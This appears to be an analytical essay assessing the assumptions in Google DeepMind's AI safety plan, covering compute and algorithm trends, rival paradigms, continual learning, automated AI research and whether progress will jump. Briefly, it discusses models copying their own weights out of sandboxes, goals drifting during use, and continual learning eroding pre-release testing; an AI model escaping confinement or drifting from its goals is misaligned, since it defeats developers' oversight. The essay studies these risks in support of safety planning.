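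Someone has probably exceeded it. Vladimir Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimated that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train, and thought that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was probably one of them. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-4 would have reached that level in the spring of 2026, so his estimate gives no sign of a stall. He inferred the figure from hardware and prices, which makes it weaker evidence than a disclosure.

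According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A developer can therefore make progress for a time while using less computation for its largest training run.

The companies' total computing power is easier to track. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the company's computing power grew about 4× a year, allowing for better chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth in spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. This spending also covers research and serving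 users, so it is a better guide to how much a company could put into training than to how much it does.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations looks reachable by 2030. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that such a run would need about 6 gigawatts of power, and OpenAI has forecast that it will have more than 10 in 2027. Epoch AI also calculated that a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations would correspond to 100 million H100 equivalents, so 2 × 10²⁹ would take roughly 22 million. One company would therefore have to devote to a single model about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which amounted to about 20 million H100 equivalents.

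### Money, time and data

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of it. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. It also saw hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

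For now, the leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. For the industry to keep growing at 4× a year, even with better chips, it would have to more than double its capital spending annually. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thought this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

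The expansion already shows some financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year (*AI data centers*). The companies would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money, leaving the expansion more exposed to changes in investor sentiment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had named investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

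Data center construction and power supply have kept up so far. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, growth will have slowed to a doubling every ten or eleven months. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

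Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but this source of growth is close to its limit. Epoch AI calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because a developer that starts later can use better methods, and that frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep training computation growing at the same rate.

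The outlook for data is more disputed. Nesov expects developers to run short of fresh training data from 2027. He estimates that the largest model of 2028 will have 4.5 times less data than it could ideally use, and the largest model of 2031 will have 15 times less. Developers can reuse data several times, with some loss of benefit. In 2024, Epoch AI expected data to last, because it counted images, audio and video as well as text and thought that AI-generated data could add substantially more. One reader of Nesov's essay pointed out that outsiders do not know how much data the companies hold, and it is hard to tell from the public evidence who is right.

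From these limits together, Nesov projects training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. Growth would stay near 4× a year until 2028 and then fall to about 2.2×. The run that Shah and colleagues expected to be feasible in 2030 would arrive about a year late, which is a small error for a forecast of 10,000-fold growth. The slower growth afterwards would matter more than that delay.

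### How fast algorithms are improving

The other part of the 11× figure, the yearly gain in efficiency, has become less certain since 2025, and recent estimates mostly point to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many benchmarks on a single scale and found larger yearly gains than earlier work had, though its results were broadly consistent with that work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

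Ho now guesses that software improves about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2× and 50×. He also concedes that his earlier study may have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine, as another researcher argued, because it assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given moment. If computation grows 5× a year, his range implies that effective compute grows between 10× and 250× a year. The 11× in the 2025 calculation is near the bottom of that range, but nobody has measured the rate well enough to say much more than that progress is fast.

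Multiplying the two rates is also a problem, because the gains in efficiency depend partly on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements in language models since 2012 on small models and could explain only a modest part of the gains that earlier studies had reported. Most individual changes saved less than half the computation. Several together made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Two changes had benefits that grew with the size of the run: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. On a logarithmic scale, these two account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

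If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the apparently steady flow of new algorithms comes from running a few good ones on ever larger computers. Slower growth in computation would then also slow measured progress in algorithms. Pachocki, who works at a leading company, similarly sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling. The evidence is thin, however, because Gundlach and colleagues experimented on very small models and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Ho also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thought better data probably explained this. That gives some reason to expect progress to continue even if computation grows more slowly.

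### Whether anything looks like a wall

As of the end of 2026, there is no sign of an indefinite slowdown in AI progress. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models have improved more than twice as fast as models without reasoning training, as measured by Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three.

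The strongest argument that today's methods could stall concerns the years after 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training computation will then grow three to four times more slowly, just as natural text runs out. The next large advance could take decades if AI has not reached crucial thresholds by then and reasoning training mainly draws out abilities that models already have. That conclusion requires both conditions, and the speed of progress since 2024 makes the first less likely to hold. Epoch AI also expects computation to become harder to scale but sees no reason to predict a halt in 2029, since companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

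Such a slowdown would leave the current paradigm in place but make each further step more expensive, giving investors a stronger reason to look for a cheaper way to build AI.

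## Whether a different kind of AI could replace it

Even if scaling keeps working, researchers could find a better way of building AI. Shah and colleagues give three reasons to think this unlikely in the near future. The current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise. As long as it keeps delivering progress, companies have less reason to pay for research into alternatives. They also know of no mature alternative that is nearly as promising.

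### The advantages of the leading approach

The cost of training a frontier system grew about 2.4× a year between 2016 and 2024, and Nvidia, the largest supplier of the chips, grew roughly 30-fold in five years. Companies plan such investments well ahead, and changing them is expensive. Shah and colleagues therefore expect a new paradigm to run less efficiently in data centres designed for the current one.

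The head start in expertise comes from the job market. Companies want people who can work with today's methods, so universities and employers train them, and those people are best placed to improve those methods. As a sign of demand, Shah and colleagues cite 6.8 million enrolments in AI-related courses on the teaching platform Coursera in 2023. That is weak evidence about research, since few people who take an online course go on to design learning algorithms.

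The success of current methods also discourages companies from looking for alternatives. An unproven approach is a riskier investment and usually takes longer to pay off, and a company that switches may be left with data centres and staff suited to the old methods. This argument depends on the evidence that scaling will keep working. If progress slows after 2028, companies will have more reason to look elsewhere, which would make a replacement more likely, though Shah and colleagues treat a slowdown and a replacement as separate objections.

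Shah and colleagues concede that rising costs could encourage a shift to a different kind of AI even if progress with current methods doesn't stall. If each generation of models needs far more capital than the last, a cheaper route to the same abilities becomes more attractive. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, had raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, which aims to build models that use less computing power and adapt better to individual tasks. Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract "the vast majority of research investment".

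They say they know of no rival approach, mature or nascent, that comes close to competing. They call this argument "not decisive" because history contains many paradigm shifts and they cannot know about everything under development. The history of their own field supports this caution. Neural networks were a minority approach to image recognition until 2012, when one trained on two graphics cards made for video games won the main competition by a wide margin. Within a few years almost everyone had switched to neural networks.

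### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argued that AI trained mainly on human data is approaching a limit. They gave two reasons: developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the data that can improve a strong model, and human data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Silver led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning.

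Their remedy is an agent that produces its own data by acting and observing what happens. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software to check them.

The agents Silver and Sutton propose would learn over months or years, whereas a chatbot usually carries little from one conversation to the next. The agents' rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's marks in a Spanish exam, instead of an expert's opinion of their advice. Silver and Sutton think that relying on such opinions limits an agent, because it cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. The user would still have some control over the reward. If someone asked for help getting fitter, the agent could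 combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user said they were.

This approach falls well inside Google DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm, although Silver and Sutton call it a "paradigm shift". It uses large-scale learning and search, and the Go program that Silver led is one of the two main examples Shah and colleagues give of that paradigm. Silver and Sutton also wrote that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already good enough to build on. They thanked Shah for his comments on the paper, which appeared in the same month as the safety plan he led. Language model developers have also adopted part of the idea by training models on rewards from automatic checks.

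Sutton's views have since become more radical. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He wrote that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". He aims to build a mind with a trillion adjustable weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Epoch AI expects a leading training run in 2030 to need 6 gigawatts, which would be enough to run 300 million such minds.

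Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes the historical pattern that Shah and colleagues cite, in which general methods overtook those built on human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called large language models both a positive and a negative example of this pattern. He said they made enormous scaling possible but depend on what people have put on the internet, which is finite.

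Developers can generate more data artificially, but Javed answered that somebody still has to decide which of it is worth learning from. If engineers want a drone to navigate by echolocation, they need experts to work out what data would teach it. They would not need those experts if the drone learned from its own flights. The interviewer objected that companies had trained self-driving cars largely in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them against the real world, and that an agent should do both for itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much human work artificial data requires, and that amount may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

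Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue his version. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5.1 billion, which was Europe's largest seed round, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the planned system would learn everything from its own experience, with no pretraining. Such a system, if it worked, would depart from how developers build frontier models now but still fit the broad definition.

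Ineffable's first months are mixed evidence for the claims about money and expertise. Its whole seed round would cover about ten days of Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the current paradigm still attracts far more capital. But the capital is less tied to particular methods than Shah and colleagues suggest. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable rents Nvidia chips from Google Cloud. Kahn (2026) found in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that four of the six senior people who joined Silver had been his colleagues at DeepMind. Existing chips and experts seem useful to at least this rival, so the head start may protect the companies that own the data centres better than it protects their methods.

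### World models and a return to research

Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build AI around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next and how the agent's actions would change it. In his 2022 position paper, the model learns largely by watching, much as an infant does. It predicts the important features of a situation and ignores unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. The agent then searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome.

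Silver and Sutton also want world models. In their example, a health assistant could predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast, and choose accordingly. Every part of this is learning or search, so if LeCun succeeds, his approach would replace the language model but remain within the current paradigm as Google DeepMind defines it. He has founded a company to develop the approach. According to The Decoder, many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way.

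Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made a less specific argument in a podcast interview in November 2025. He divided recent AI history into an age of research, which lasted until about 2020, and an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers, because making everything larger would no longer transform what AI can do. In his view, the main weakness of models was that they generalise far worse than people, who learn new skills from few examples.

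His company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to make one product, a safe superintelligence, through "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs". It also hopes to "scale in peace", which suggests that computation will still matter. It does not name its method on its website, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method fits Google DeepMind's definition. The lack of visible rivals is therefore less reassuring, because a company that releases nothing until it has finished will not look like a mature alternative beforehand, however well its research is going.

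### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes a replacement that would disrupt the developers' plans much more. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes that large language models will never lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from "brain-like AGI", based on a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance picture a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He writes that many of them, when asked directly, agree that the methods might change, but then answer every other question as if they won't.

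Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and runs across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a relatively simple and very general learning algorithm exists. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has yielded more than toy simulations.

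He expects this algorithm to need "frighteningly little" computation. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. In that case, tens of thousands of people and groups could build one. He also thinks it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He thinks such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

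Brain-like AGI fits Google DeepMind's definition badly. It would be a learning system, as the second of the definition's three ideas requires, but the first idea is that scaling up computation and data is important, and Byrnes expects a system that barely needs such scaling. Developers would presumably scale it up once they had it, so someone could argue that the paradigm had survived. The practical effect matters more here than the definition. A head start in data centres is little protection against a rival that can do without them, and safety plans written for a few large companies would not reach most of the people able to build brain-like AGI.

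The weakest part of Byrnes's case is the numbers, which he presents as guesses and mostly defends elsewhere. Brains show that a better algorithm exists, but not that anyone is close to finding it, and decades of neuroscience are some evidence that it is hard to find. Readers of the essay also objected that researchers have designed several alternatives to the transformer that match its performance without clearly exceeding it, which suggests that better designs bring smaller gains than he expects. In Byrnes's favor, one reader estimated that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, already costs only about $200,000. That much computation is roughly a seventieth of what went into GPT-4. If a brain-like algorithm is within reach, many research groups can afford to look for it.

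Byrnes also gives a reason not to be reassured by the lack of mature rivals to today's methods. If turning an unimpressive prototype into superintelligence takes 30 person-years of work, a small team could do it within a few years and a large one in months. Companies that wait for a strong rival before changing their plans would then have little time to change them.

### Models that keep learning after release

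Silver, Sutton and Javed all want AI that keeps learning while people use it, which researchers call continual learning. Existing developers could add it to language models without replacing the current paradigm. It is therefore the best test of how far the broad definition supports conclusions about safety.

In simplified form, each step of training adjusts a weight like this:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ

Here wᵢ is a weight, gᵢ measures how much the model's latest error would grow if that weight rose slightly, and αᵢ is the step size, which controls how far the weight moves. The step sizes are positive during training, but developers today in effect set them all to zero when they release a language model. A continual learner would keep them above zero and go on adjusting its weights in response to what happens after release.

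New learning tends to overwrite old learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that spends a month learning one company's accounting system may get worse at chemistry. Sutton considers the problem "totally curable". The abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, outlines a system in which every part learns continually and every weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. In principle, such a system could protect the weights that hold settled knowledge while changing others quickly. Neither the abstract nor the interview describes a system built this way that rivals a frontier model.

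Frontier models have a partial substitute. They can use information from earlier in a conversation, and many assistants save notes about a user to read later. When the interviewer mentioned this in 2026, Sutton answered that the models' weights never change. That is a stricter standard than the one in his paper with Silver, which counted adaptation within a conversation as a form of learning from experience. Developers also keep fine-tuning their models after release, but normally between versions, so they can test each version before releasing it to the public.

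Continual learning would remove that pause. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly and releases it to a million users, each with a copy that keeps learning for a year. The test results apply only to the original model. By the end, there may be a million different models, some with abilities or habits that no tester has seen. The developer could instead merge what the copies learn into one model, but then a bad habit picked up from a few users could spread to every user's copy. Sutton looks forward to developers copying an experienced agent instead of training a new one from the internet, and the copy would inherit whatever the original had learned.

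None of this would take the model outside Google DeepMind's definition. Shah and colleagues discuss a related danger, in which a model's goals drift as it reasons at length during use, but they leave it to future work. So a developer could be right that the current paradigm will continue and still find that its checks before release no longer have much value.

Silver and Sutton see both safety benefits and risks in agents that keep learning while in use. Such an agent could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it, and users' feedback could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. They say this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. These benefits also depend on the agent learning the right lesson from each correction. To check this, the developer would have to keep testing the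 agent for as long as it is in use, which is much harder than testing a fixed model once.

### AI that looks for the next paradigm

The argument from expertise depends on people doing the research. But Shah and colleagues' own plan allows for AI that automates it, which would make the number of people trained in today's methods less important. AI could study an unfashionable approach without anyone risking a career on it, and a project that would take a human team ten years might become fast enough to fund.

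Some companies are already trying to automate the search for better learning methods. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, did early work of this kind in 2025, when he had AI search for new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn expects Ineffable to continue this work, and reports that many leading developers aim to build AI that can improve its successors with little human help. Shah and colleagues expect such AI to do much the same kinds of research as people for the foreseeable future. That research could still lead to a paradigm shift, since people produced all the previous ones.

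Byrnes doubts that language models will find the next paradigm by themselves. He compares them with earlier research aids, such as Google's search engine and the programming library PyTorch, which helped researchers without replacing them. He adds that being wrong about this would make little difference to his concerns, because he mainly worries about what happens after the shift to that paradigm.

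The comparison with research aids may understate what AI can contribute. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, which suggests that AI can find its own approaches. Inventing a learning algorithm is a different task, because researchers must run experiments to find out whether an algorithm works, whereas they can check a proof line by line. But if the next paradigm needs as little computation as Byrnes expects, AI could run many of those experiments.

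Automated research would weaken the argument from sunk investment less than the argument from expertise. The companies with the most chips could run the most automated researchers, so they would have a good chance of finding the new paradigm first. They would also have less reason to fear a switch if the new methods ran on the same chips. The shift might then begin inside a company with a safety plan, but it could be very fast. If the work could be divided perfectly, 1,000 automated researchers working at human speed would complete Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in about 11 days.

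## Approximate continuity, or progress without large jumps

Automated researchers could also make AI improve very quickly within the current paradigm. Google DeepMind's plan allows for this, because approximate continuity rules out large jumps relative to inputs but not fast progress in calendar time. Shah and colleagues expect general AI abilities to "scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, so a huge gain from an ordinary increase in those inputs would violate the assumption.

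### What the plan gains from it

Smooth progress lets a developer try a safety method on one generation of models, see where it fails and fix it before a somewhat stronger generation arrives. It also means the developer doesn't have to protect against arbitrarily capable AI. Shah and colleagues prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful systems for later. If models are getting better at hacking, for instance, the company can improve its detection of misuse in advance, and strengthen the sandboxes that confine models before any model can copy its own weights out.

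Under this assumption, the company can get the foresight it still needs by extending current trends, but only if it knows what its current models can do. Shah and colleagues therefore value releasing models in stages, since users together are likely to discover an ability that the developer missed.

Less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins. A developer can sometimes mount a crash effort after a surprise, but Shah and colleagues consider this too expensive as a general strategy. If progress were completely unpredictable, no developer could afford adequate protection. They can accept sudden improvements that meet three conditions:

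- **Not too large:** a model does not go in one jump from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
- **Not too frequent:** surprises are rare enough for the developer to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- **Not too general:** the improvement affects a narrow ability and does not extend across the board.

The first condition reflects their view that severe harm requires complex plans, which an unreliable model would usually fail to carry out. The third relies on bottlenecks. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding flaws in software, but lost track of long projects, would struggle to run a major cyberattack alone. It could still help a skilled human attacker, so even a narrow jump may do some damage.

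### Smooth in inputs, explosive in time

To examine whether automated research could set off runaway progress, Shah and colleagues use a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA⁻ᵝIᵏ, with k = λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, t is time and I is the research input. The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the pace. If λ is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

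Now suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of computation, c. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so I = cA. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = θc^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

If γ is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If γ is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If γ is above 1, the percentage rises, and growth is "hyperbolic". γ is above 1 when λ is larger than β, so that the benefit of more automated researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

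If λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and θc^λ = 1, with t in years and A starting at 1, then γ = 1.25 and A = (4/(4 − t))⁴.

| Years | Efficiency (A) | Growth over the past year | Research input, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2× | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.1× | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 16× | 256 |

Efficiency rises faster and faster over time, but it forms a straight line when plotted against research input, because the columns for efficiency and research input are identical. The formula gives an infinite value after four years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

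The straight line comes from the model's assumption that I = cA, not from evidence about AI, so the example shows only that explosive growth over time is compatible with smooth growth relative to inputs. Efficiency also differs from ability, so an AI system could in principle gain an important ability all at once while its efficiency rose smoothly.

In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say they also count sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, because it would have much the same consequences. They measure this acceleration relative to inputs too, so the assumption would fail if each additional unit of research suddenly began to yield far more ability than before, but not if progress only became faster in calendar time.

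Whether real software research would grow hyperbolically is uncertain. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio λ/β for several fields. A ratio above 1 implies hyperbolic growth. For computer chess, which had the best data, they found 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that ratio, if λ is again 0.75 and θc^λ is 1, efficiency reaches only about 12 after three years, compared with 256 in the example. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and some other fields, their median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The example's ratio of 1.5 therefore illustrates fast growth and is not an estimate.

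The model also treats thought as the only input to research, which makes growth look too fast because researchers need computation for experiments as well as for running automated researchers. It makes growth look too slow by assuming a fixed stock of computation, since developers would probably keep buying chips. Economists disagree about the pace of change more broadly. Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that a rapid acceleration of the whole economy was probably a century or more away. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of human mental work to nearly all of it, while effective compute rose 10,000-fold.

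### Why large jumps should be rare

Shah and colleagues begin their case for approximate continuity with a general argument about fields where many people are trying hard to improve the same thing. The work divides into many smaller problems. Some are complements, so progress on one is of limited use until researchers solve the others, and a breakthrough moves the bottleneck elsewhere. Others are substitutes. Overall progress on these is the sum of many contributions, so a lucky year for one team makes little difference to the total. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which leaves fewer large ones to stumble on later.

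The argument about substitutes depends on how independent the contributions are. Suppose that overall progress is the average of *n* contributions, each with variance σ², and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

σ² [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

With 100 unrelated contributions, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of a single contribution's. If each pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.25, it is about half, and adding more contributions hardly reduces it. An idea that improves every part of training at once would create such a correlation. Shah and colleagues expect the contributions to be "at least partially decorrelated", so averaging should make large jumps less likely, but they do not estimate by how much.

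History gives some support for approximate continuity. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for cases of extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. In several cases, at least one measure advanced by more than it would have in a century at the earlier rate. After this extensive search, Grace concluded that the chance of such a discontinuity in AI was relatively low. She did not find the arguments for treating AI as an exception compelling, though she did not think she had decisively refuted them. Shah and colleagues give no figure for the base rate of such discontinuities.

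Shah and colleagues accept that this history may be a poor guide after a large enough paradigm shift, which could bring new problems and a different rate of progress. Approximate continuity therefore depends partly on paradigm continuation. A radically different training technique within the current paradigm would probably follow its own smooth curve, as the transformer did when it replaced the LSTM, but developers might start at a point on it well above the old curve. Shah and colleagues think such a jump is unlikely but do not rule it out.

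### Predicting broad benchmarks

The more direct evidence comes from language models. If abilities grow smoothly with inputs, researchers should be able to predict a large model's scores from those of smaller ones. Shah and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 that tried this or something similar.

Owen extrapolated overall scores on two broad collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU, to models trained with ten times as much computation, and was off by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of the computation. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying scores explained most of the results of many families of models on eight standard benchmarks. The most important score, which behaves like a measure of general competence, rose smoothly as training computation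 grew by five orders of magnitude.

These results favour the assumption, but Owen's margin of error is wide. A model predicted to score 50% might score 30% or 70%, which could be the difference between an unreliable assistant and a useful one. If training computation grows 4× a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a developer's prediction could be off by that much between one major generation and the next.

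All of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so it provides almost no information about the reasoning models that followed. The studies also mostly held prompting methods and the software around a model constant. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that combining larger models with better tools and post-training might reveal bigger jumps. They are particularly concerned that someone outside the company could discover a new technique that works on models already in public use. Many users could then quickly gain access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

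### Abrupt gains on single tasks

Performance on individual tasks is much less predictable than broad averages. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have, smaller models lack, and researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence and found that most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. Only a few took a model from chance to above 90%, the kind of jump that would worry them most.

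They describe two such gains, one by GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, and one by GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find problems on which larger models do worse. Each gain came with an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. A developer that tested models at smaller steps might have seen a steep climb instead of a jump. Ruan and colleagues also showed that abilities that looked emergent in the earlier work became predictable with a better method and more data points.

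Schaeffer and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2023 that most apparent emergence results from how researchers score models. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its score is then p¹⁰. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, the performance curves became smoother and easier to predict.

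The dispute is partly about whether to use an all-or-nothing measure of success or one that rises smoothly. A program with one wrong line may fail completely, and a plan with ten steps fails if any step does. Shah and colleagues concede that people ultimately care about the all-or-nothing measure, and that researchers may be choosing the smooth one only after they have seen the jump. This concession seems more damaging than they suggest. They find it reassuring that severe harm requires carrying out complex plans reliably, but reliability over many steps can rise abruptly while performance on each step improves smoothly.

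Better measurement can give some warning. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will most likely fail every time in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 5,000. A developer that tests this heavily can track an ability while it is still too unreliable to be dangerous. Such testing is harder for tasks that take hours or cost a lot to run, and it cannot help with an ability that nobody thought to test.

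The counterargument that Shah and colleagues find most compelling is that models might pass a threshold of coherence in their reasoning that makes many new things possible at once. There is a small precedent, since asking a model to reason step by step began to help only when models were large enough. But performance with step-by-step reasoning was improving smoothly with scale, and the threshold was the point where it overtook performance with direct answers. The best achievable performance began to improve faster at that point, but it did not jump. Other technologies also have thresholds and rarely make large jumps, so Shah and colleagues expect the effect to be small.

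Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed five ways for AI to improve suddenly: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. Shah and colleagues expect all five to play a significant role. They agree with him that cycles and recursion, in which AI improves the process that improves AI, could drastically speed up progress in calendar time, but disagree about whether this would produce jumps relative to inputs.

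### What "continuous" means

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives the views of one author at the institute, criticizes OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". The author points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when new results match the trend in past data, a definition from the research group AI Impacts. OpenAI seems to want the word to reassure people, since it treats a continuous world as one in which developers can learn safety by trial and error. But it also expects that within a few years AI will start to make the world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". Such a change could be predictable and still be unmanageable. The author adds that if OpenAI means change will be slow and gradual, its own forecast contradicts that.

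The worked example shows how much depends on the definition.

| Source of the definition | Meaning of "continuous" | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each system is somewhat more useful than the last | With one release a year, the steps grow from 3.2× to 16× |
| AI Impacts | New results match the trend in past data | By year three, efficiency is eight times what the first year's growth rate would predict |
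| Google DeepMind | Abilities make no large jumps relative to inputs | Efficiency stays proportional to research input |

The objection is strongest against OpenAI, which finds continuity reassuring but doesn't say how quickly it expects the steps to come. It is weaker against Google DeepMind, which says that progress may be too fast for people to react without help. Still, Google DeepMind's definition of continuity allows a great deal of growth, so it offers less reassurance than a stricter definition would.

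Mowshowitz's *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025) praised the company for stating its assumptions and accepted most of them, but called this one "scary as all hell". He gave some weight to the arguments from history and competition but was not confident in the conclusion, and he expected more jumps once AI began to improve itself. He also complained that the plan does not make clear how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption. This seems fair, because the move from chance to above 90% gives only a rough idea of "too large" for a single task, and Shah and colleagues give no number for how frequent or general the advances would have to be. People inside the company could therefore disagree, after a surprising advance, about whether the assumption had failed.

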